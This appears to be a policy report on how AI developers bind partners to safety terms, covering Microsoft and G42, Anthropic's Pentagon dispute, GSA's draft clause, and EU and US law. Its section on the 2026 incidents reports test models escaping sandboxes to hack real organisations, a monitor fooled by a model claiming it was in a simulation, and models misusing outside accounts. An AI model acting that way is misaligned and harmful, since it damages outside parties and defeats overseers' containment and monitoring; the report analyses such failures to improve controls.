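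4. G42 reports on its use of the chips, and the company or American officials check the reports.
5. If G42 breaks a condition, the company can sue on the contract, while the department can revoke the licence, seek penalties or refuse future exports.

The maximum civil penalty for each violation is a fixed sum of several hundred thousand dollars or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. A breach involving $1 billion of chips could therefore lead to a $2 billion fine. Wilful violations are crimes, with prison sentences of up to 20 years. But the risk of losing future chip supplies probably matters more to G42, because an AI company that can't buy new chips will soon fall behind its competitors.

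In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, subject to security and reporting requirements. The UAE joined Pax Silica, an American initiative on economic security and technology supply chains, on 14 January 2026. G42 used to receive American technology largely through Microsoft, but now has its own authorisation. Its access therefore depends less on its private agreement with Microsoft and more on the government's conditions.

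There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on this kind of sanction. First, export policy depends on diplomacy, and an administration that wants the UAE as an ally may overlook a late report or a minor breach. Second, the government mainly wants to keep chips and technology away from its rivals, which only partly overlaps with AI safety. A guarded building protects model weights as well as chips, but a licence condition about Chinese users won't make anyone test a model for dangerous capabilities.

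### Whether a powerful partner would accept safety terms

G42 accepted outside conditions on its security because it wanted chips that it could not easily get elsewhere and that the US government could block. An AI developer rarely has that much power over its main partner. OpenAI, for example, needed Microsoft's money and servers. Microsoft has invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI since 2019, according to Republic World's *'Amateur City'*, and in the 2025 agreement OpenAI contracted to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

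Microsoft needs OpenAI too. One of its executives testified that it had made nearly $9.5 billion in revenue linked to OpenAI by March 2025. OpenAI's bargaining position over hosting has also improved since the 2026 amendment, because it can take its products to other clouds. But Microsoft already has its licence until 2032 and does not need to accept new conditions to keep it.

OpenAI has the best chance of getting safety terms when Microsoft wants something new. The deal that extended Microsoft's rights to models made after AGI also introduced the words "appropriate safety guardrails". The wording is vague, but it suggests that Microsoft would accept some safety condition in exchange for a valuable right. The unpublished contract may contain stricter terms, so the public summaries are weak evidence of what Microsoft refused.

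Microsoft would probably accept duties that also bind OpenAI more readily than one-sided instructions, since it agreed to the joint board and has reason to want better information from OpenAI. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that he repeatedly asked OpenAI's directors why they had dismissed Altman in November 2023 and never got a meaningful explanation. He called their handling of it "amateur city". A mutual duty to report serious incidents and changes in safety leadership would have helped him and entitled OpenAI's directors to hear about the test in India.

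OpenAI would find it much harder to get the power to delay Microsoft's products. Microsoft went ahead with Bing despite OpenAI's warnings, and it could fairly object that OpenAI, which also sells AI products, might delay a launch for commercial reasons and call them safety reasons.

The companies have already agreed to let outside experts verify a declaration of AGI, a question on which billions of dollars once depended. Similar experts could settle disputes about whether a model has passed its safety tests. They would need a short deadline, and the model would stay unreleased until they decided. In October 2026, Smith called for "real and effective" AI safety standards and outlined Microsoft's proposals for the industry (Deccan Chronicle, *Microsoft President Brad Smith Calls For 'Real And Effective' AI Safety Standards*, 2026). OpenAI could reasonably ask Microsoft to write those proposals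 into the contract.

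## Use restrictions in military sales: Anthropic, Palantir and the Pentagon

In March 2026 the US defence department barred contractors from using Claude in their work for the department, after Anthropic refused to let the military use the model for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Those limits were in Anthropic's usage policy, which reached the military through contracts with other companies. The department responded with its own contract terms for the same chain of suppliers, over which it had much more power than Anthropic did. By November the courts had blocked only part of the ban.

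### How a usage policy reaches a military user

In November 2024 Anthropic announced that it would offer Claude to US intelligence and defence agencies through Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments, with AWS as the cloud host. In an arrangement like this, an analyst types a question into the software of the integrator (here, Palantir), and Claude, running on the host's servers, answers it. The agency may have no contract with Anthropic.

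The usage policy, like any other term, therefore binds the agency only if it flows down through the integrator's contract and any reseller's. If the integrator omits it or replaces it with a vague promise to obey the law, the agency can, without breaching its contract, use the model for lawful purposes that the developer forbids.

Anthropic wrote a special version of its policy for defence work, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). The companies that supplied Claude to the department agreed to this version, which allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection, but always prohibited the two uses that later caused the dispute.

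Judge Lin called the policy "a purely contractual limit". Since March 2025 the department had used Claude Gov, a set of models for national-security users. Once a model is running on the department's systems, Anthropic can't read the prompts, change the model or shut it down. A monitor gives each prompt a risk score, but it can't block anything and Anthropic can't see the scores. Anthropic would therefore learn of a breach only if the department, a partner or a journalist revealed it.

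### The demand for all lawful uses

The department did not object to the restrictions at first. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the company.

That autumn the two sides began discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil, a department platform. The department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and let the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services, so any exception for Anthropic would then have departed from a department-wide rule.

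Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the department or any other agency. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Judge Lin later pointed out that these threats treated Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

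### The case for each side

The department mainly argued that elected leaders and their appointees should decide how the military fights, within the law. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". According to the radio station WFMD, department spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in autonomous weapons without human involvement or in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal.

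Emil Michael, the official who negotiated with Amodei, also had a practical objection. He said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to either restriction. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), from a conservative think tank, argued that a vendor with this kind of control over lawful uses creates "operational uncertainty".

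Amodei accepted that the department makes military decisions. He argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given the harm a mistake could cause. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address. For instance, an agency might lawfully buy the location records of millions of people. Human analysts could study only a few of the records, but a model could use all of them to build profiles of individuals. Amodei also offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

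If the department wanted neither use, the restrictions would have constrained it little in ordinary cases. The disagreement mattered for borderline cases and who would decide them. Michael's objection is fair, since an officer can't pause an operation to ask a company's lawyers what counts as mass surveillance. But it is a reason to define the terms precisely and agree on exceptions in advance, which would have left the limits in place. Parnell's assurance was also weaker than a contract term, because a later official could change the policy without asking anyone outside the government.

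### The ban on Anthropic's customers

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving some six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this ban would have stopped a company that makes army boots from using Claude to answer customer emails. The government later conceded that no statute allowed such a broad ban.

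The formal notices, dated 3 March, were narrower. They relied on two statutes that let the department exclude a supplier, including a subcontractor, from certain purchases because of supply-chain risk. Two days later the department's chief information officer told officials to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and to write the ban "into all current and future contracts" with defence companies. The ban now passed through the department's contracts to many of the companies that used Claude, much as Anthropic's restrictions had reached the department through a chain of contracts.

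The effects went beyond defence. State Department staff were told to cancel everything with Anthropic and "strip them out as a sub". One Anthropic partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model on a Food and Drug Administration contract. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns. The company estimated that a lasting ban would cost it 50–100% of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and several billion dollars of its 2026 revenue overall. These are Anthropic's own figures, but the government did not rebut them.

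The partners' reaction is easy to understand. If an integrator earns $500 million a year from the department and saves $5 million by using Claude, it will give up Claude even if it thinks the ban is probably illegal.

### Two courts, two statutes

Anthropic sued in California and Washington on 9 March. Its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) accepts that the department may choose its contractors, negotiate terms and manage subcontractors through ordinary procedures, but objects to the department's use of a law meant to prevent sabotage.

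| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court |
|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic challenged | Trump's order, Hegseth's order and the designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | The designation under 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Decision | Mostly for Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the department, 2–1, 25 September 2026 |
| Main reason | The government punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had no real basis to suspect sabotage | The department reasonably feared that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse military tasks |
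| Practical result | The wider ban, including on contractors' unrelated business, is unlawful | The department may remove Claude and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department |

Judge Lin found that section 3252 covers covert acts such as hacking or hidden code, and that openly insisting on a contract term is not such an act. She also relied on what officials did at the time. On 4 March, a day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei a draft contract and wrote, "we are very close here".

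The department argued that its ordinary power to choose suppliers was not enough, because Anthropic could still reach the department's systems as a subcontractor. This gap is real in principle, since prime contractors usually choose their own subcontractors. Judge Lin replied that Michael had not raised this concern in his memo justifying the designation, and that existing rules already restrict subcontracts with firms the government has barred.

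In April the appeals court refused to suspend the other designation, citing the risk of judges managing how the department gets AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that a supply-chain risk depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. The majority had "no quarrel" with the California ruling and accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions.

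The two results are compatible partly because the statutes differ. Section 3252 refers to an adversary that may sabotage a system or "otherwise subvert" it. Section 4713 uses the words "otherwise manipulate", which the majority took to mean "arrange, operate, or control", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. This reading is very broad because every software company arranges how its product works. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson's reading fits a law about sabotage better. She wrote in dissent that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026)).

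On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample for a forecast, but the breadth of the majority's reading gives the full court a good reason to rehear the case.

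### The proposed clause for civilian agencies

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that agencies across the government can buy from. On 6 March 2026, a week after Trump's order, it released a draft AI clause, GSAR 552.239-7001. The text is dated February, so GSA had probably begun writing it before the break with Anthropic. On 17 June it proposed a revised version, retitled to cover data within large language models, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026). The revision was still a proposal when the industry commented on it in August. The terms described here come from the March draft, and GSA may have changed any of them since.

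GSA's draft *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) defines a "Service Provider" as a company that directly or indirectly provides, operates or licenses the AI system but is not a party to the government's contract. A model developer two or three tiers down would fit this definition whether or not it counts as a subcontractor. The definition therefore does not depend on whether a general hosting agreement is a subcontract, a disputed question that makes other federal clauses uncertain.

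The draft makes the contractor responsible for the Service Provider's adherence to the clause, much as European data-protection law makes a processor liable for its sub-processors. It does not require the contractor to copy the clause into its subcontracts. An integrator that doesn't want to pay for a developer's breach would itself have to negotiate matching promises from the developer, despite the limits on federal flow-downs in commercial subcontracts.

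Several terms would conflict with the kind of usage policy that AI developers normally write.

| Subject | Typical usage policy | GSA's March draft |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | Excludes certain uses even if they are lawful | Any lawful government purpose |
| Refusals | The model or a filter may refuse a request | No refusals based on the company's "discretionary policies", but no duty to retrain the model |
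| Review of prompts | Staff may examine suspected misuse | Staff may look at government data only when strictly necessary to provide the system or respond to an incident |
| Withdrawal | The developer may suspend a customer that breaks the rules | The government's licence is irrevocable while the contract lasts |
| Conflicting terms | The policy applies | The clause overrides the policies of both the contractor and the Service Provider |

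The sentence about retraining leaves an odd gap. The contractor would apparently not have to change a model that its developer trained to refuse certain requests, but it would have to turn off a separate filter that blocks the same requests. A developer that wanted to keep a restriction would then have a reason to build it into the weights, where it is harder to adjust for a customer with a legitimate need.

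The override would bind a developer that sells directly to GSA, which would sign the clause and give up any conflicting policy. But a developer that sells through an integrator signs nothing with the government, so the clause can't cancel the integrator's promises to the developer. If an agency wanted to use the model for a lawful purpose that the developer forbids, the integrator would have to either refuse and breach the federal contract, or agree and risk losing the licence it needs to supply the model. To avoid this, the integrator would ask for a version without the restrictions before bidding, or choose another developer.

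Some of the draft's other terms would help with safety. The contractor or developer would have to report security incidents within 72 hours and keep the relevant logs for at least 90 days. The contractor would also have to tell the agency about any change that materially weakens the model's safety guardrails within seven days of identifying it. Developers rarely get promises this specific from their own partners. The draft also lets an agency and its contractor change the terms on permitted uses in an individual order, so a developer could still keep a restriction if the agency were willing.

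Industry objected to the process as well as the content. GSA released the draft as part of a routine update to its contracts instead of through normal rulemaking, and Sheppard Mullin's *GSA's New Proposed "American AI" Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026) complained of a very short comment period. Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026) warned contractors that the clause would take precedence over their commercial licence terms. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) argued that the draft would undermine its own objectives and Trump's wider AI policy. Integrators would also be responsible for the conduct of a developer whose systems they may not be able to inspect.

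### What a developer can still enforce

A restriction trained into a model stays with the weights, even if every contract below the developer omits it. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, supplied through other companies, and it refused some of the agency's prompts without a flow-down clause requiring it to. Nobody had intended the refusals, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem.

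Training Claude to refuse is an imprecise way to enforce the two restrictions in this dispute, though. If an analyst asks Claude to match a name to an address, the model can't easily tell whether this is a single inquiry or one of ten million. A surveillance programme could consist entirely of requests that look harmless on their own. Someone would have to examine the pattern of use to detect it, and Anthropic can't do that on the department's systems. The department also tests each new model before using it, so it could reject one that refused too much.

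Technical control can also count against the developer. The department first justified the designation partly by claiming that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. Its lawyers dropped that argument after Anthropic showed that it had no access to deployed models, which a developer with a remote off switch could not have shown. The appeals court majority cited Anthropic's admission that it "encodes restrictions into Claude" as support for the designation. Under that ruling, the department can more easily call a developer a risk if the developer is better able to enforce its policy.

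Withdrawing service is slow because Anthropic can't switch off a copy that is already running. It can end its contracts with partners and decline to supply newer models, but the old copy would keep working and gradually fall behind competitors' models. The government also might not let Anthropic withdraw on its own terms. Hegseth had raised the possibility of compelling Anthropic to provide Claude, and Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help during the phase-out.

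An independent inspector with a security clearance could solve part of the problem by reading the risk scores that Anthropic can't see and reporting only whether the pattern suggested a forbidden use. The department would then not have to show its operations to a company or ask one for permission. But this would work only if the department accepted the restrictions, and in 2026 it did not.

Anthropic's refusal was also less effective because the department had other suppliers. Within hours of the break, OpenAI announced a deal with the department. Amodei dismissed the deal's safety measures as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff. When only one developer insists on restrictions, the department can replace it, and integrators will too. If every leading developer had insisted on the same two restrictions, the department would have had to accept them, use weaker models or try to compel one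 of the companies.

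## Outside testers and vendors: the incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into real organisations' computer systems during tests of the models' hacking skills. The security company Irregular provided the test environments in all cases, and the models had internet access when they were supposed to be cut off. Anthropic has since published stricter rules for outside testers, and OpenAI has promised to review its own. The developers' contracts with Irregular are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether Irregular broke a clear clause or the contracts contained none.

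### Four developers and one tester

Developers often give outside testers a model without the filters that normally stop it from helping hackers, because the filters would hide what the model can do. The tester has a more dangerous version than ordinary customers get, and the developer relies on the tester's environment to contain it.

Anthropic published the first disclosure, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), on 30 July. OpenAI had just revealed a separate attack by its models on Hugging Face, and Anthropic responded by searching 141,006 of its own test runs. It found six runs that had reached three real organisations. Anthropic stopped its cyber tests on 23 July, the day the search began, and told Irregular and the three organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it could reach had not noticed the break-ins. Anthropic later found a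 fourth incident, from January, in transcripts that the first search had missed.

Irregular told its other customers within days. OpenAI heard on 29 July (OpenAI, 2026). Griffin and Metz report in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing* that Meta also learned of its incident from Irregular. According to The Tribune's *Google’s Gemini breaks out of test environment to hack three external firms*, Google heard in late July but said nothing publicly until the Wall Street Journal asked in September. Google argued that its model's three break-ins in May did not warrant disclosure because the model did no damage and stopped once it recognised the mistake.

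| Developer | Went public | Stated cause | How it learned | Who told the victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 30 July | A "misunderstanding" with Irregular and a misconfiguration | Its own search | Anthropic |
| OpenAI | 4 August | A misconfiguration in the testing environment | From Irregular | Someone did, but OpenAI did not specify who |
| Meta | 5 August | "A misconfiguration by Irregular" | From Irregular | Not specified |
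| Google | 18 September | Irregular said internet access was unintentionally available | From Irregular | Google, which also told federal authorities |

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* concentrates on one test, in which its engineers gave a fictional company a name that matched a real website. Models from several customers attacked that website. In such a case, each developer could assume another had warned the victim. Irregular says it "ensured that the affected parties were notified", but doesn't say who notified them. A testing contract could avoid this uncertainty by naming the company that must warn the victims and setting a deadline.

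Irregular also traces the problem to "a single evaluation scenario", which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's report that each of its first three incidents involved a different scenario. If Anthropic is right, switching off one faulty test would not have fixed the problem.

### Misunderstanding or misconfiguration

The developers' explanations have different implications for the contracts. If Irregular agreed to cut off internet access but didn't, it probably broke its agreement. If the two sides had different ideas about whether the test should have internet access, the agreement may have been unclear.

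In the same post, Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular and said that neither company had known about the misconfiguration. After the summer's disclosures, a source told Axios that the developers and Irregular "weren't fully aligned on the exact testing procedures and safeguards" (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). The source also said the tests were typically internet-enabled. Irregular has since promised a clearer process for agreeing each test's setup with its customers, which also suggests that the old process left room for confusion. However, the source is anonymous, and a company may promise a clearer process after any embarrassing failure, whatever the cause.

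Meta blamed Irregular. Anthropic accepted that both sides could have checked the connections beforehand and reviewed the logs more thoroughly, and said it would approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". That was fair, since Anthropic had told Claude in the prompt that it had no internet access without making sure this was true.

Congressman Greg Casar asked who at Anthropic or Irregular, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing the network logs. Casar (2026) complained on 2 September that Anthropic's reply had not addressed the question. A good testing contract would assign that responsibility in one sentence. Anthropic's contract may well do so, in which case someone failed to do the job it assigned them.

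Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record (*Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*) that Irregular's own report did not give dates, name the people responsible for the fixes, or offer any way to verify them. "Nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader," he said. A customer with audit rights could ask Irregular for all three.

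### Confidentiality terms

The unpublished contracts may also limit what testers can tell the public. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) describes an October Reuters report that Anthropic and OpenAI, worried about trade secrets, had sought significant control over what evaluators publish. The report doesn't establish what either company's contract with Irregular contained.

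Irregular behaved much as a company with strict confidentiality terms would. On 7 August it declined to say whether any other clients were affected (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*), though it had already told Google about the May break-ins. Irregular says it timed its own report to follow its customers' public comments "out of respect for their respective processes". It may have stayed quiet out of courtesy or commercial caution rather than because of a contract, since a company that tests unreleased models depends on its customers' trust.

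Developers have a reasonable case for some secrecy, because testers see models before competitors do and a careless report could reveal unfixed weaknesses. But a confidentiality clause should not stop a tester from warning victims or other customers with the same problem. Irregular did warn the other developers, so either its contracts allowed this or it decided the warning was worth the risk.

Anthropic has agreed to be much more open with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and is investigating the four incidents. The agreement gives METR wide access to transcripts and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information with it. It runs for eight weeks at first, and both sides must agree to any extension. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as it needs, but giving METR the right to extend the agreement on its own would be safer in case the findings are embarrassing.

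### Contractors who used Claude without its weapons filters

A developer's own mistake can also give a vendor too much access. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced classifiers for its customers' chats to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. It did not run them on its contractors' chats until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. That left 133 million chats unfiltered, or about 400,000 a day. Anthropic disclosed the lapse in its Risk Report of 14 August.

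A flow-down clause would not have fixed this, because Anthropic was responsible for running the missing safeguard. The contracts could have banned contractors from asking about weapons, but developers use classifiers because some people ignore such rules. Ending a vendor's contract would not have helped either, since the vendors presumably had no control over the classifiers.

An internal rule requiring someone to test the filters on a vendor's access before opening it might have helped. A test prompt would have exposed the gap on the first day. The contract could also require the vendor to report when a filter seems to be missing, although many contractors wouldn't know what the model was supposed to refuse.

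### New requirements for testers

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, announced the most detailed changes. Anthropic had paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models, and resumed them under a set of practices. It asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to them. By default, the tester should:

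- run the test in a sealed environment whose only outside connection is to the model itself, and verify this before every evaluation
- have the model look for weaknesses in that environment first, under close human supervision
- confirm that the task can be solved, since a model with an impossible task is more likely to look elsewhere
- state in every prompt which targets and actions are allowed
- monitor the model continuously, and alert a person and end the test if it goes beyond those limits

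Anthropic follows the same practices in its own tests. It is preparing similar ones for partners with access to Claude Mythos 5, which also runs without cyber safeguards.

These practices are much more specific than the "appropriate safety guardrails" in OpenAI's deal with Microsoft. It also makes sense that they apply based on access to an unfiltered model rather than the contract's value.

As published, though, they would make an incomplete contract clause. They don't set a deadline for telling Anthropic or a victim about an incident, and they don't mention a right for Anthropic to inspect the tester's systems. They also don't require a tester to bind its own subcontractors, such as a freelancer who builds a test or a company that rents it servers. The contracts may cover all of this. An inspection right would be particularly useful because otherwise the tester both sets up the environment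 and confirms that it is safe.

Anthropic first said it had "asked" testers to commit to the practices, but later described them as requirements that partners must meet before running unreleased models without cyber safeguards. Anthropic can enforce that condition without going to court, by withholding the model from any tester that doesn't comply. This resembles the defence department's rule that a prime contractor must check a subcontractor's certification before awarding it the work.

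OpenAI promised on 4 August to review how it agrees the scope of outside tests, handles requests for internet access and learns about incidents. Meta promised a full retrospective. Google said it had worked with Irregular on changes to Irregular's testing.

Anthropic and OpenAI both said they looked forward to continuing their work with Irregular, and Google did not announce an end to its own. There are good reasons to keep working with Irregular. It told OpenAI about the problem two days after hearing from Anthropic, and testers would be less likely to report their mistakes so quickly if each report lost them a customer. Switching to another company would also have meant trusting an environment that might have undiscovered faults.

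Sharing a tester meant that one company's mistake affected four developers, but also that one developer's search exposed the problem for the other three. Developers could keep that advantage by agreeing in advance that a tester must tell all its customers about a flaw in a shared environment.

### Would better clauses have prevented the break-ins?

Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if Irregular's environments had been isolated as intended. If so, a contract clause requiring isolation would have prevented them, provided Irregular followed it. But the clause would not have helped if an engineer had left a connection open by mistake and Irregular had not noticed.

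Clearer wording would have helped more if the two companies had misunderstood each other. A one-page test plan could have required them to agree, before the test began, on whether the model should have internet access. Writing such a plan takes so little effort that it is worth doing even if confusion was only part of the cause.

A right to audit transcripts would probably have helped less than one might expect. Anthropic says it generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts from high-risk tests, after the tests had finished. A random 1% sample of the 141,006 runs would have had about a 6% chance of including at least one of the six bad ones (1 − 0.99⁶), and even a 10% sample would have missed all six more than half the time. An engineer could have found the open connection by trying to load an outside web page from the test environment. A clause requiring this check before every test,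 with the result sent to the developer, would have had a much better chance of preventing the incidents.

The contract should also require the tester to try its monitor on known incidents, because monitors differ in quality. When Anthropic tried its new monitors on records of the incidents, those that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. But a monitor that reviewed the model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident, which Anthropic considers the most worrying, because it accepted the model's claims that it was in a simulation. A tester using that monitor would have complied with a clause that required only "monitoring" and still missed the attack.

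Some tests need internet access because real attackers use it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, deliberately gave models access in a test that began on 25 July. Models from OpenAI and another developer then used outside accounts and services in ways AISI had not authorised. AISI noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the activity within about an hour, but did not tell OpenAI until 3 August. It told The Record that its investigation found no harm. A ban on internet access would not have suited this test, but clear instructions about how the models could use the internet might have helped. A 72-hour reporting clause would have required AISI to tell OpenAI sooner.

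Time is another constraint. Irregular says it runs thousands of simulations before a model's release, usually within 48 to 72 hours. Anthropic now wants testers to probe their environments "at length" first. A developer that adds this work but keeps the old deadline would push testers to cut corners, as Walmart's deadlines allegedly did with its suppliers. The contract should give the tester enough time and money to do the checks.

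Developers can't rely on the models to stop by themselves. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 test, that model was willing to do something severely harmful about 80% of the time, and two newer models misbehaved in about 30% of attempts. Anthropic is unsure how well these results predict behaviour outside a simulation, but 30% is far too high for a tester to treat an open connection as a minor fault.

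A clause could make the tester pay the developer's costs after a break-in. But Irregular had raised $80 million in a funding round and reported revenue in the millions, so a large enough claim could ruin it. The victims have no contract with either company, so they would need to bring a claim under other laws. In August, none of the companies answered The Record's questions about whether victims were considering legal action or whether the police had been in touch.

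## What AI laws require of partners and what a contract would have to add

AI laws in Europe and the United States mainly regulate the company that trains a frontier model, and place few duties on its cloud host, testers or resellers. EU law makes the developer responsible for securing the buildings where its model runs, even if another company owns them. California can fine a developer that breaks its own published safety framework. Neither law gives the developer power over its host, so the developer has to get it by contract. Most of the terms it would need already exist in defence procurement, data protection or supplier codes.

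### Suppliers under Article 25 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's one general rule on supplier contracts covers only high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Under Article 25(4), the provider, which is the company that puts the system on the market, must have a written agreement with any company that supplies a model, tool, service or component for it. The agreement must set out the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task, are not. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 25*, includes amendments from July 2026. The same package postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for most systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

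Article 25(4) makes suppliers help their customers, but a frontier developer needs help from its host. If a recruitment company builds a high-risk system on Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Amazon has to help that company comply. Amazon does not have to help Anthropic under the article unless Anthropic is itself the provider of a high-risk system. The required help is also limited to complying with the Act's rules on high-risk systems, which cover matters such as accuracy, data quality and record-keeping and have little to do with biological weapons.

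Suppliers often have their own suppliers, and Article 25(4) is unclear about these indirect suppliers. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, compares two designs. In the bilateral design, the provider makes an agreement with every supplier, however remote. In the chain-based design, the provider makes agreements only with its direct suppliers, which get what they need from their own suppliers.

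The chain needs far fewer agreements than the bilateral design. Suppose 100 companies each build a high-risk system on the same platform, which relies on nine outside models and data services. If every company contracts with the platform and all nine suppliers, they need 1,000 agreements (100 × 10). If every company contracts only with the platform, which then contracts with the suppliers, the total is 109 (100 + 9). A provider also may not know who the remote suppliers are, and the operator of a search engine that an AI agent consults while running may not know that the search engine is part of a high-risk system.

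Schnurr recommends the chain, and would limit the duties in Article 25(4) to suppliers that have a direct contract with the provider concerning the system. Higher up, the duties would depend on "back-to-back" contracts, in which each company passes its own obligation to its supplier. He wants regulators to issue guidance on how far the requirements should travel. This is probably the closest published proposal to an AI flow-down clause, but it leaves out the part of data-protection law that makes flow-down reliable, which is a legal duty to repeat the terms at every tier. If the platform forgot to ask its model supplier for test results, that supplier would owe nobody anything. (Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or contributed to the project behind the paper. They are not responsible for its conclusions, though large suppliers would benefit from a narrow reading.)

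The Act lets the EU's AI Office publish voluntary template terms for these agreements, and private templates already exist. SCL's *EU AI Act Contractual Clauses* (2024), from a British society for technology lawyers, has clauses on cybersecurity, automatic logs and corrective action. A developer could borrow some of the wording, but the clauses deal with high-risk systems and would need a lot of rewriting to cover model weights.

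### Securing someone else's building

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. Article 53 requires a developer to give information about its model, including the usage policy, to companies that build the model into their own systems. The European Commission's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page offers a standard form for documenting the model. But receiving a usage policy doesn't oblige a company to follow it, so the developer still needs a contract term that does.

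Article 55 applies only to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are roughly the most capable ones. The developer must ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure, as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*. For a hosted model, that infrastructure is the host's data centre. Much like a defence contractor that must "ensure" its cloud provider's security, the developer therefore can't excuse a weak data centre by showing that the host promised to protect it. The Commission can fine the developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. These rules took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission's enforcement powers began a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission does not appear to have fined anyone under these rules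 yet.

Developers can use a voluntary code to show that they comply. The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) lists security measures that its signatories promise to take, or to replace with something that achieves the same objective. Several of them would need the host's cooperation:

- a register of every device and location where the weights are stored
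- alerts if someone copies the weights to an unmanaged device
- confidential computing with attestation, "as appropriate"
- entry to data centres only for people who need it, with regular inspections for intruders and unauthorised devices
- background checks on employees and contractors who might get access to the weights

The code applies these measures to "unreleased" weights. That seems to include the weights of a model already on sale through a cloud service, because the security commitment lasts until the developer publishes the weights for download or securely deletes them.

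Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Microsoft have signed the code, but only as developers of their own models. The code comes closest to flow-down in a recital, which says that cooperation with licensees and downstream companies "may involve entering into agreements to share information". The code doesn't require signatories to make such agreements, and the recital doesn't mention hosts.

Under the UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), an organisation that relies on an outside company to handle AI security risks in its infrastructure should get assurance that the company can do so, but the organisation has to decide what counts as assurance.

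### California, New York and Illinois

Three American states have passed similar laws on frontier models, which all three define as models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Most of the duties fall on "large frontier developers", whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. New York had originally planned to count spending on computing power instead, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

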